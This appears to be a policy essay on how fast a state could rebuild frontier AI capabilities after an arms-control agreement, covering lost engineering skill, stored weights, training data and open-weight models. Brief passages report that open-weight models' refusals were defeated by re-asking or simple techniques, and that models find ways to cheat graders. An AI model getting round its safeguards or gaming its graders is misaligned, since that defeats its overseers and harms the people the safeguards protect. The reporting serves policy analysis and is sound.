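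Hardware changes also make old experience less useful. At Meta, faults in the chips' computing units used to be the top cause of interruptions, but Salpekar and colleagues now rank them fourth, behind memory and other parts. Failures in the devices that plug into each server were once negligible but now cause 18 percent of interruptions. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s.

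New chips can also arrive before anyone has written good software for them. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes "many early frustrations" after the company took early delivery of Nvidia's B200 chips. *mai 1*, a technical summary of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 model, reports a productive share of 90.0 percent for a run on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Meta achieved a higher share with four times as many older chips, although the two companies may measure it differently.

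Some changes of hardware cause little trouble. Marin's engineers moved their 32-billion-weight run from one generation of Google's chips to an older one, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says the software made this possible after a slight adjustment. How much a change of hardware matters in a rebuild also depends on the agreement. If the agreement also stopped chip development, the engineers would return to machines they already knew. The nearest nuclear parallel to a change of hardware is the new plant for Fogbank.

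Training code can stop working as expected because it relies on software that other people keep changing. Argonne trains its models with an adapted version of a public program, and Foreman counted 46 updates to the public version in seven weeks, any of which could have changed the results. After each update, the team runs 50 training steps and checks that the numbers match the old ones exactly. Weapons factories had no equally easy way to check whether a process still worked. A state that expected to rebuild could also store the entire software environment with the code and run it unchanged for as long as it had suitable chips.

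### What keeps it alive

Records will probably preserve more of the skill in AI than they did in weapons production, where even a detailed specification left gaps. Training code leaves fewer gaps because a computer runs it exactly as written. The code doesn't show why the engineers chose each setting or what they tried first, but logs like Marin's record some of that.

Interconnects estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, though this is one practitioner's rule of thumb. For example, more than twenty people worked on Tülu 3, a post-training project at the Allen Institute for AI, but two to four engineers could now apply the same methods.

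Permitted work would also keep people in practice, much as civil nuclear power keeps some weapons-related skills alive. Engineers allowed to train small models would still prepare data, find bugs and predict results, but they would get less practice with the problems of scale. At the per-server failure rate of Meta's 32,000-chip job, a 1,000-chip job with eight chips to a server would fail about twice a week. The 100,000-chip job failed about 80 times a day. A rebuilding state could avoid part of this difficulty by using fewer chips for longer.

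Engineers have already built some of their skill into software, as companies did with PCR. Meta's diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of roughly 1,500 failures that Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused. Foreman describes a run at Argonne that stopped without an error message one evening in May 2026. Software there detected 30 minutes without output, replaced a machine and restarted the run with nobody present. When OPT-175B was trained, a person would have had to do this.

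AI assistants could preserve a wider range of skills, including some that no dedicated tool covers. Cloutier and colleagues judge that recent open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. A state could store such a model on disk for five years and then use it to repair old code, read logs and train new staff. Its abilities would not fade in storage, as a team's do when engineers retire or get out of practice, though they would be limited to the chips and software of its own time until somebody supplied newer manuals. Weapons designers had nothing comparable, because their simulation programs needed an expert to adjust them.

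It is harder to say how much of a large training run such an assistant could manage. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that AI's help with AI research was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected this to change within a few years. This may already be an underestimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, by Cloutier and colleagues' count. Tests in which AI agents reproduce published machine-learning papers would not answer the question either, because a test has to be cheap enough to repeat many times, and a two-month run on tens of thousands of chips is too expensive for that.

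### How long relearning might take

Nobody has measured how fast engineering skill in large training runs fades. The closest thing to a figure for restarting after a break comes from Tülu 3, which took from mid-July to 21 November 2024. Interconnects estimates that the team would have needed about a month less if it had worked on such projects all year. BLOOM, an early open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, is an example of starting almost from scratch. Hugging Face recalls that dozens of contributors spent a year building its software and data, when almost nobody outside a few companies had done anything like it.

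These two cases suggest that lost skill might add between a month and a year to a rebuild. Good records and capable AI assistants would push the delay towards the lower end. The estimate is shaky for a run at today's frontier, because Tülu 3 was a post-training project that started from someone else's finished model and BLOOM was tiny by current standards. A team that has never kept 100,000 chips working together may need longer than either case implies.

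## Stored model weights

A state that kept a copy of its old model can skip most of this relearning, because its engineers only have to run the model.

### What the file contains and what it costs to keep

A weight file is a very long series of numbers, produced by training and grouped by network layer. Developers keep it with a short description of the network's design and a table for converting text into tokens. The file doesn't include the training data or the training code, so it isn't enough on its own to repeat the training run.

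A model file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. At one byte (eight bits) per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Developers often round the weights to save space. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses four bits per weight for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion weights, which comes to 500 gigabytes. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the models' sizes. Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, but even a model ten times the size of Kimi K2.6 would fit on a few disks.

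Cloud storage costs roughly $25 per terabyte a month, so storing a one-terabyte file of model weights for five years costs about $1,500. Repeating a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 350 million H100-hours, or roughly $700 million at $2 an hour, which is about the rate behind the published cost of Olmo 3. That is nearly half a million times the cost of storage, and it covers only the final run. If final runs make up between a tenth and a quarter of development computing, as they did at the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, the file preserves the result of roughly $3 billion to $7 billion worth of computing.

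Some companies already keep their old models. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make them available again. Keeping models in service is the expensive part, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, was retired in August 2026, and the company retires models to free capacity for new ones. Anthropic therefore already takes working models out of service for commercial reasons while keeping their weights.

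### Restoring a model from storage

Engineers first copy the file to a data centre, which takes about 15 minutes per terabyte over a fast connection. They then compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and compare it with the one they recorded when they stored the model.

The state then needs chips with enough memory to hold all the weights. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, according to Epoch AI, so a 500-gigabyte model takes up less than 4 percent of it. Most of the rest can hold the text of users' conversations.

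For each token of an answer, the chips read all the weights from memory, but one reading can serve many users. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a single user who submits 8,000 tokens and wants 1,000 back waits about 0.9 seconds. If 870 users do this at once, each waits about 1.3 seconds. Beyond 870 users, the speed of the chips' arithmetic becomes the limit, and waits grow in proportion to the number of users. After allowing for the inefficiencies of real systems, Epoch AI estimates that one rack produces 400,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 11,000 users at 35 tokens a second each, which it treats as the slowest acceptable speed.

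Serving software, such as the widely used open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, splits the model across the chips and groups users' requests. SemiAnalysis points out that long conversations use a lot of the fastest memory, so the software has to move some of their data to slower memory without losing much time. If the state stored the old software and still has the old chips, the model should start within hours. Adapting the software to unfamiliar chips might take engineers weeks, or months if they also wanted it to run efficiently.

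Commercial models also depend on separate systems, which have to be stored too. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, block dangerous requests and answers, while other software lets the model search the web or run programs. Engineers could probably replace a lost tool connection in days and a lost classifier in weeks. A state that wants the model for its own laboratories could leave the classifiers out. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

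These two models were also recently shut down and restarted. On 12 June 2026, three days after their release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also reported that Fable 5 was back worldwide.

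During the shutdown, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the technique that had worried the government. This took less than three weeks, and switching the model back on took about a day. Anthropic kept its staff, chips and software throughout, so these times are close to the fastest possible. A restart after five years would take longer, mostly because of the chips and software needed to run the model.

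A lack of chips is the most likely reason that getting a stored model running again would take months. A state that kept its chips under inspection could switch a few racks to running the old model in a day. A state that scrapped its chips would need only dozens or hundreds of new ones to run the model, compared with many thousands for a training run.

### Running the model on few chips

An agreement could leave each party too few chips to offer the model to the public. A limit of 1,000 chips, for example, would allow about 14 racks. Agents that work through long documents or large programs need much more memory than ordinary users, so this estimate uses Epoch AI's worldwide figure for requests of 128,000 tokens. That figure works out at about 10,000 output tokens a second per rack, enough for 300 agents. The 1,000 chips could keep about 4,000 agents working day and night.

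This would be no use for a service like Google's, which processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second, but it could be very useful to a weapons laboratory or a military hacking unit. Rebuild time is measured until a working system exists, so a limit on chips barely lengthens it for a state with stored weights, though it does restrict how much the state can do with the model afterwards.

Some ways of preventing large training runs would not prevent anyone from running a stored model. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with chips outside the group, which makes it impractical to train a large model across many groups. They chose the limits so that the chips could still run models efficiently. But a group of 128 GB200 chips has more than 20 terabytes of memory, so it could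 also run a forbidden model whose weights had been stored.

### What the file is worth later

While a file sits in storage, the chips that can run it improve. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year. The 4.6-fold estimate also reflects improvements in memory and in the connections between chips, which matter for long tasks. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 suggests that each unit of raw computing capacity could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

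In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Both this figure and the 4.6-fold figure include growth in the number of chips worldwide, so an agreement that stopped chip production would remove much of the gain.

Better software can get more output from the chips a state already has. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 without changing the large model's weights.

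Chips designed for a particular model can speed it up much more. TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026) reports that a chip the startup Taalas designed around Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, runs it about 48 times as fast for each user as Nvidia's B200. The figure is Taalas's own, and a state would need far longer to design and produce such a chip than to load a file.

The state can also train the old model further, as the Tülu 3 team did with another company's model. If post-training methods improved during the agreement, the state could apply them to its stored weights and get a stronger model than the one it gave up, without repeating pre-training.

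A stored model still loses value in some ways. Its training data ends before the agreement began, so it would not know about five years of events, new software or changes to the systems it was supposed to attack or defend. Search tools and further training can fill some of these gaps. Defenders may also have repaired the weaknesses that made the model dangerous in that time.

The model may also fall behind newer ones. GPT-5 scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability in August 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI changed its method that month, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

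Progress at that speed would make a five-year-old model a poor match for a rival's newest one, but only if the rival had kept developing new models. If both sides obeyed the agreement, neither would have anything better than its old model. But a state that restored its weights because the other side had been cheating for years might find that its old model was no longer enough.

### What an agreement can do with the files

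Negotiators have four main options for the weights of a model that both sides want to give up. The times below are rough estimates and assume that the state still has suitable chips and no other copy of the weights.

| Option | What the state must do to restore the model | Rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and use under supervision | Put the running model to forbidden uses | Hours |
| Lock away at home | Break the seals and load the file | Hours to weeks |
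| Hand to a custodian | Get the file back, or train again | Depends on the custodian, up to the time for retraining |
| Destroy | Train again | Months or years |

Locking the weights away gives the other side a warning if they are removed, but very little time to respond. North Korea removed international inspectors' seals and cameras from its nuclear facilities in December 2002 and restarted a reactor about two months later, whereas loading a model could take less than a day.

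A custodian could be a neutral country or an international body. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi suggests a similar arrangement for a different purpose, in which others could take over Anthropic's stored weights if the company closed and hold them until they were safe to release. Under an agreement, the custodian might hold only the key to an encrypted file, or several countries might each hold part of the key, so that none could restore the model alone. Rebuild time would then depend partly on how long the custodian resisted political pressure to allow access, and if it always refused, the effect would be the same as destroying the weights. The parties would also have to trust the custodian to protect the weights from theft and not to use them itself.

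Destroying the weights adds the most delay, and some proposals would require it for particular models. It also prevents anyone from using the model later if researchers find a way to make it safe. It would conflict with promises to keep weights, such as Anthropic's. Nothing in the table affects open-weight models, since anyone may already have a copy.

### Why nobody can prove that the last copy is gone

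Inspectors can run a copy of a model on tests to make sure that the file is genuine, then watch the state shred the disks that hold it. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that could help with the tests by letting one side check which model is running without seeing its weights. They doubt, however, that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state.

None of this rules out a second copy. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works just as well. A widely used model may already exist in many places, because every group of chips that serves it holds the weights in memory and developers keep backups. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. A government might therefore honestly but wrongly believe it had destroyed every copy. Inspectors would have to search every disk in the country to be sure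 none remained there, and the state might also have a copy abroad.

Fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon, is easier to account for than model weights because nobody can copy it. Inspectors can take the amount a country started with, add what it produced, subtract what it used or exported, and compare the result with what is in storage. Production also leaves evidence. The metal and graphite inside an old reactor change in ways that let scientists estimate how much plutonium it made. After South Africa gave up its weapons, inspectors checked its declared uranium against the records of its enrichment plant. Inspectors can't do an equivalent calculation for a file of weights, because copying it uses up nothing they could measure.

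Even for fissile material, the records never match the physical stock exactly. When the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, the two differed by 2.8 tonnes, out of about 111 tonnes that the country had made or acquired. Measurement errors and material stuck in pipes probably explain most of the difference. But the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 350 bombs.

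Chips are more like plutonium than weights are, because a state can't copy them and has to get them from a small number of factories. Inspectors who can't find a hidden copy of the weights might still stop anyone from running it by tracking chips, but their records would have to be very accurate. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025. If 1 percent of those were missing, they would fill about 470 racks, enough to run roughly 140,000 agents on long tasks.

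People are another source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes could be used to check many kinds of claim, including claims about AI models. Someone who helped keep a secret copy might report it, and this becomes more likely as more people are involved. But storing a file takes very few people, and their silence would not prove that no copy exists. A restart would take more people, as well as chips and electricity, so the other side is more likely to notice a restart than to find the file.

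### How laboratories protect weights

Laboratories already try to limit copies of their weights, because a thief who took them would get the model without paying to train it. They publish only the outlines of their security. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic announced more than a hundred controls for its most capable models. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because weight files are large, copying one under this limit would take a long time, and security staff could notice.

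These measures may not stop a major government. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable states, and they judged that no company could yet reach it. Scher and Thiergart list protection against theft among the measures governments should start early, because it takes years to develop.

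Good security would help inspectors, because a developer with few copies of its weights and complete access records can show more convincingly where the weights have been. But controls designed to stop thieves would not stop a company's own government from ordering a copy before an agreement took effect. The access records would also come from the side under inspection. Inspectors could be more confident about a model trained after the agreement began, if they had monitored the data centre from the start and the weights had never left it.

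## Retained training data and data pipelines

A state that destroyed its weights needs data to train new ones. Text takes up about four bytes per token, so 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, would take up about 60 terabytes. That fits on a handful of large disks, and five years of cloud storage would cost about $90,000. Replacing the data could cost far more, depending on the kind of data.

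### What a laboratory holds

Much of the raw web text for pre-training comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of billions of web pages, so a laboratory would only have to replace its own cleaned version. AI models now write a large part of the pre-training text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online list of training sets, counts over 8 trillion tokens of model-written text produced for the model, including 6.5 trillion of web text and 800 billion of code.

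The people who write and rate answers for post-training can be expensive. Recruiters now offer lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). According to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), Mercor, which supplies such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from AI model developers, and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

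Laboratories also own reinforcement-learning environments, such as a copy of a code repository where the model must fix a bug, or an imitation of Airbnb's website. A grader, usually another program, scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry, heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task and around $300,000 for a good imitation of a product like Slack. They also cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At those per-task prices, $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks.

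### How a data pipeline works

For example, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents when they built the training data for Olmo 3. Simple filters for spam, very short pages and non-English text removed 85 percent of them. The team then deleted exact copies, near copies and passages repeated across many pages, which left 9.7 billion documents, or 36.5 terabytes of text.

Next they sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To choose the mix, they trained many tiny models, with 30 million weights each, on different proportions and used the results to predict which would work best. The best mix had a far larger share of science and software text than the web does. They repeated the best documents up to seven times and dropped many of the worst. Adding scientific papers and code brought the mix to 5.9 trillion tokens.

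They then generated material that the web lacks. For example, they produced 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of 7,500 maths problems. To grade a new source, they usually trained a partly finished model on ten billion tokens, half from that source and half from the web, and compared it with one trained only on web text. For maths alone, they ran 80 such trials on 25 sources and kept five.

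### What the finished data saves

A state that kept the final mix can skip these trials. For a model like Olmo 3, this would save little compute. The 80 maths trials together took about 3 percent as much compute as pre-training the 32-billion-weight version, if each trial used ten billion tokens on a 7-billion-weight model. The bigger saving is in staff time, since the Olmo 3 team also ran five rounds of longer tests before settling on a mix.

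Good data also reduces the compute needed for the final training run, because the model learns more from each token. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes models with 8 billion weights trained on one trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a public dataset of filtered and rewritten web text. The best of them matched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 15 times as many tokens. Part of the gain came from a change to the model's design, which saved about 30 percent of the tokens, and part came from careful tuning. Meta had also trained its small model well past the point where extra tokens help much. Even so, a good share of the difference probably came from the data.

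Bad reinforcement learning tasks waste compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task, at 500,000 tokens each, cost $480. Using the task five times would cost $2,400, which is more than the price of most tasks. Mechanize has an interest in this argument because it sells environments, but the arithmetic is reasonable. A task whose grader accepts wrong answers also trains the model to cheat. Tasks that have already been used in one training programme are therefore worth more than the same number of new ones.

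### Data or algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that much of this fall comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Its main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025. Qwen3's design is practically identical to that of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but it performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to a larger training set that is much closer to the tasks people care about and test. He says he is fairly sure of this from experience but offers no detailed evidence.

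Millidge also mentions Microsoft's Phi models. The first, from 2023, had only 1.3 billion weights and learned to program from about 7 billion tokens of selected code and textbook-style text, some of it generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It solved about half the problems in a standard programming test, more than many much larger models did. Some researchers suspected that its training data was too similar to the test.

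Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han did this in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, using one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains seem to overlap, since multiplying them would give 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

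Two other comparisons favour data. Allen-Zhu cites tests by Nvidia in which models trained on Nemotron-CC scored 3 and 7 points higher than models trained on two earlier public datasets with the same compute. The design change in Allen-Zhu's own experiments added only 0.8 to 1.5 points on a similar set of tests. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. He guesses that better data cut that cost by a factor of 8, better learning algorithms by 5, cheaper hardware by 6, and software better fitted to the hardware by 2.5.

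This is less certain for frontier models. The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 million times fewer than the largest known run. They suspect that large models have room to learn from mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity. They also think that new designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. Epoch AI cites a study that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rose thirtyfold.

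The choice of tests also affects the result. Patel and Han used fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on one newer dataset scored worse than those trained on its predecessor, perhaps because the patents, code and legal opinions in the newer dataset were little help with such questions. Some apparent gains may also come from test questions in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test sets in public training data, and scores on several tests fell when they removed these sets.

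Epoch AI thinks that better data and larger scale both contributed substantially to algorithmic progress, but is unsure whether the numbers support either explanation. The experimental evidence for the role of data is fairly strong for small models, but nobody has published the same experiment on models near the frontier.

If Patel and Han's figure for data, 1.51-fold a year, held for large models, a state that lost its data and fell back on public datasets two years behind its own would need about 2.3 times as much compute. A 72-day run would then take more than five months on the same chips.

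### What goes stale

Stored text doesn't change, but it can become harder to replace. Website owners can block web crawlers or put their archives behind a paywall, and more of the text that remains open may be machine-written. Both would make an old collection more valuable. A company's licence to use a publisher's archive may expire, but that would be unlikely to stop a government that had decided to break a treaty.

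Graders and tasks become less useful as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves, so developers drop tasks that have become too easy, perhaps at a success rate of around 70 percent, according to Barber and Denain. This is much less of a problem for a rebuilding state than for a laboratory that keeps advancing, because the state's new model starts out weak and can learn from the old tasks again. But the state also needs the easy tasks, which the laboratory may not have stored.

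Developers also find faults in tasks they had trusted. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and a check of 138 of its problems showed serious faults in 59.4 percent, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

### What a state could make again

A state that lost its training text could replace much of it from public sources. Ettinger and colleagues released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text along with their software. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that rewriting web text doesn't require a frontier model. They had models of different sizes turn web pages into maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions, then trained new models on the results. New models trained using maths problems from a 1-billion-weight model scored 15.3 on average, compared with 14.8 for those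 using problems from a 27-billion-weight model and 13.8 for those trained on the best ordinary web dataset.

An agreement would probably permit a model of that size. The model needs about two operations per weight for each token, so writing 8 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²² operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, 1,000 H100s could do that in about six hours. Chips usually generate text much less efficiently than this, but the job should still take days or weeks rather than months. However, Niklaus and colleagues trained models with at most 6.2 billion weights on only 21 billion tokens, so their result may not hold for frontier models.

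Ettinger and colleagues recreated some data because licences restricted several datasets they wanted. Their version of one maths dataset was larger than the original and raised scores on a maths test by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. Their version of a programming dataset did worse than the original until they used more of it, with an initial gain of 5.0 points compared with 10.3.

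Some of their other material would be harder to replace. Part of it is worked reasoning from OpenAI and Google models, and nobody could produce more if everyone had switched those models off. A new model could still learn from the existing text, so stored outputs of a frontier model preserve some of its abilities even after its owner has destroyed the weights.

Expert answers and environments would probably take longest to recreate. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) presents a public hub of reusable environments run by the company Prime Intellect. But laboratories build many of their own in secret or pay four to five times the normal price for exclusive use. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that quality control was a bigger obstacle than finding experts. A grader needs many rounds of correction before models stop finding ways to cheat it.

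If Anthropic's reported budget is any guide, recreating a frontier laboratory's collection of tasks and graders might take about a year. People can write these without many chips, so a state could do much of the work while building data centres, or before it openly broke the agreement.

### Controlling data under an agreement

Proposed agreements focus much more on chips and large training runs than on data. A comment on the LessWrong post *revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that plans for a pause almost always cover only very large runs, while research on better methods uses many small ones. Much of the work on data is also small-scale, such as the Olmo 3 team's work with tiny models.

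An agreement could require the parties to delete their datasets, but, as with weights, inspectors could not prove that the last copy was gone. Suppliers and thieves may also have copies. Huxiu reports that 4 terabytes of data leaked from the data supplier Mercor. The parties would also want to keep most of their text, because they would use it to train the small models that the agreement permits.

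A narrower rule could cover only what is hard to replace, such as environments, graders, expert answers and stored outputs of the models the parties gave up. Laboratories would have to declare what they had, and negotiators would have to decide how to treat environments that are also used to test permitted models.

Inspectors would probably find it easier to monitor the production of new data. A large programme needs thousands of paid experts, who leave payroll records and contracts and might disclose the work. Some of the trade in training data also crosses borders. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open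 an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers.

The United States could stop these sales with export controls, but China has its own data companies. Neither export controls nor inspections of new work would affect a dataset that a laboratory had finished before the agreement began.

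## Published research and open-weight models that cannot be recalled

A state could delete its own weights and datasets, even if nobody could prove that it had, but it can't delete the copies that others have already downloaded. Once a developer publishes a paper, a program or a model, copies end up on computers in many countries, and no party to an agreement controls them all. This limits how far any agreement can reduce AI capabilities, because a party that still has some chips can use the best published model, whatever it has signed.

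A state can rebuild capabilities at or below the floor in roughly the time it takes to download a file and run it. It needs no secret archive for this, and inspectors would gain little by looking for one. An agreement can only remove frontier capabilities above the floor.

### Why a release is permanent

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often train the refusals out.

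Simple techniques may be enough to get past an open-weight model's safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with AISI's.

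China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). That figure probably includes many small models and repeat downloads by automated systems, so the number of people who hold a copy of any one strong model is much smaller. But a recall would fail if even one usable copy survived, since its owner could share it again.

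### How far the floor lies below the frontier

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on its capability index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months. That October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capability. Much of the difference between these figures comes from how each was measured, so they don't necessarily show that the gap is widening.

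For the 2025 figure, Epoch AI drew one line through the record scores of closed models and another through those of open models, then averaged the time by which the open line trailed the closed one. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Because the scores are noisy, Epoch treated an open model as caught up once it was statistically tied with a closed one. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

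For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. The rise from 3.5 to four months is too small to mean much, given how wide the earlier interval was.

The stricter figure seems more realistic. Open models trailed by 8 points on average in early 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months.

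The cyber figure is therefore less of an outlier than it looks. Barry compared GLM-5.3's score on a cyber version of the index with the scores of earlier closed models, and found that the best closed models had scored that high six to seven months earlier.

In July 2026, AISI reported that open models lagged the best closed models by four to seven months. The strongest open model it had tested by then was GLM-5.2, which did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI's tests had put the lag at six to ten months for most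 of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by this measure.

It has since stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so this level of skill became downloadable about five months after the closed model's release. Neither model completed the hardest network.

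Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for public tests. Its *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on one of Epoch AI's own tests, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. However, private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

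The floor therefore seems to be at least half a year behind the best released models. It is further behind the best models in existence, because the leading companies don't release everything they have, and an agreement would presumably cover those unreleased models too. But a treaty that tried to return both sides to the AI of 2024 would fail immediately, because anyone could download much better models.

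### What it takes to run the 2026 releases

Four Chinese releases in the second half of 2026 did much to raise the minimum level of publicly available AI capability. The table gives estimates of how much memory each model needs with its weights rounded to four bits, and how many Nvidia GB200 chips, with about 186 gigabytes each, would hold them.

| Model | Weights published | Number of weights | Memory | Chips |
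|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | By September | About 744 billion, if unchanged since GLM-5 | 370 GB | 2 to 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 552 billion | 276 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | At least 2.8 trillion | At least 1,400 GB | At least 8 |

These are bare minimums, because the chips also need room for users' conversations. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, the rate for large clusters, the sixteen chips needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 comfortably would cost about $500,000 to $800,000. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A state could easily afford either sum, and sixteen chips are easy to hide.

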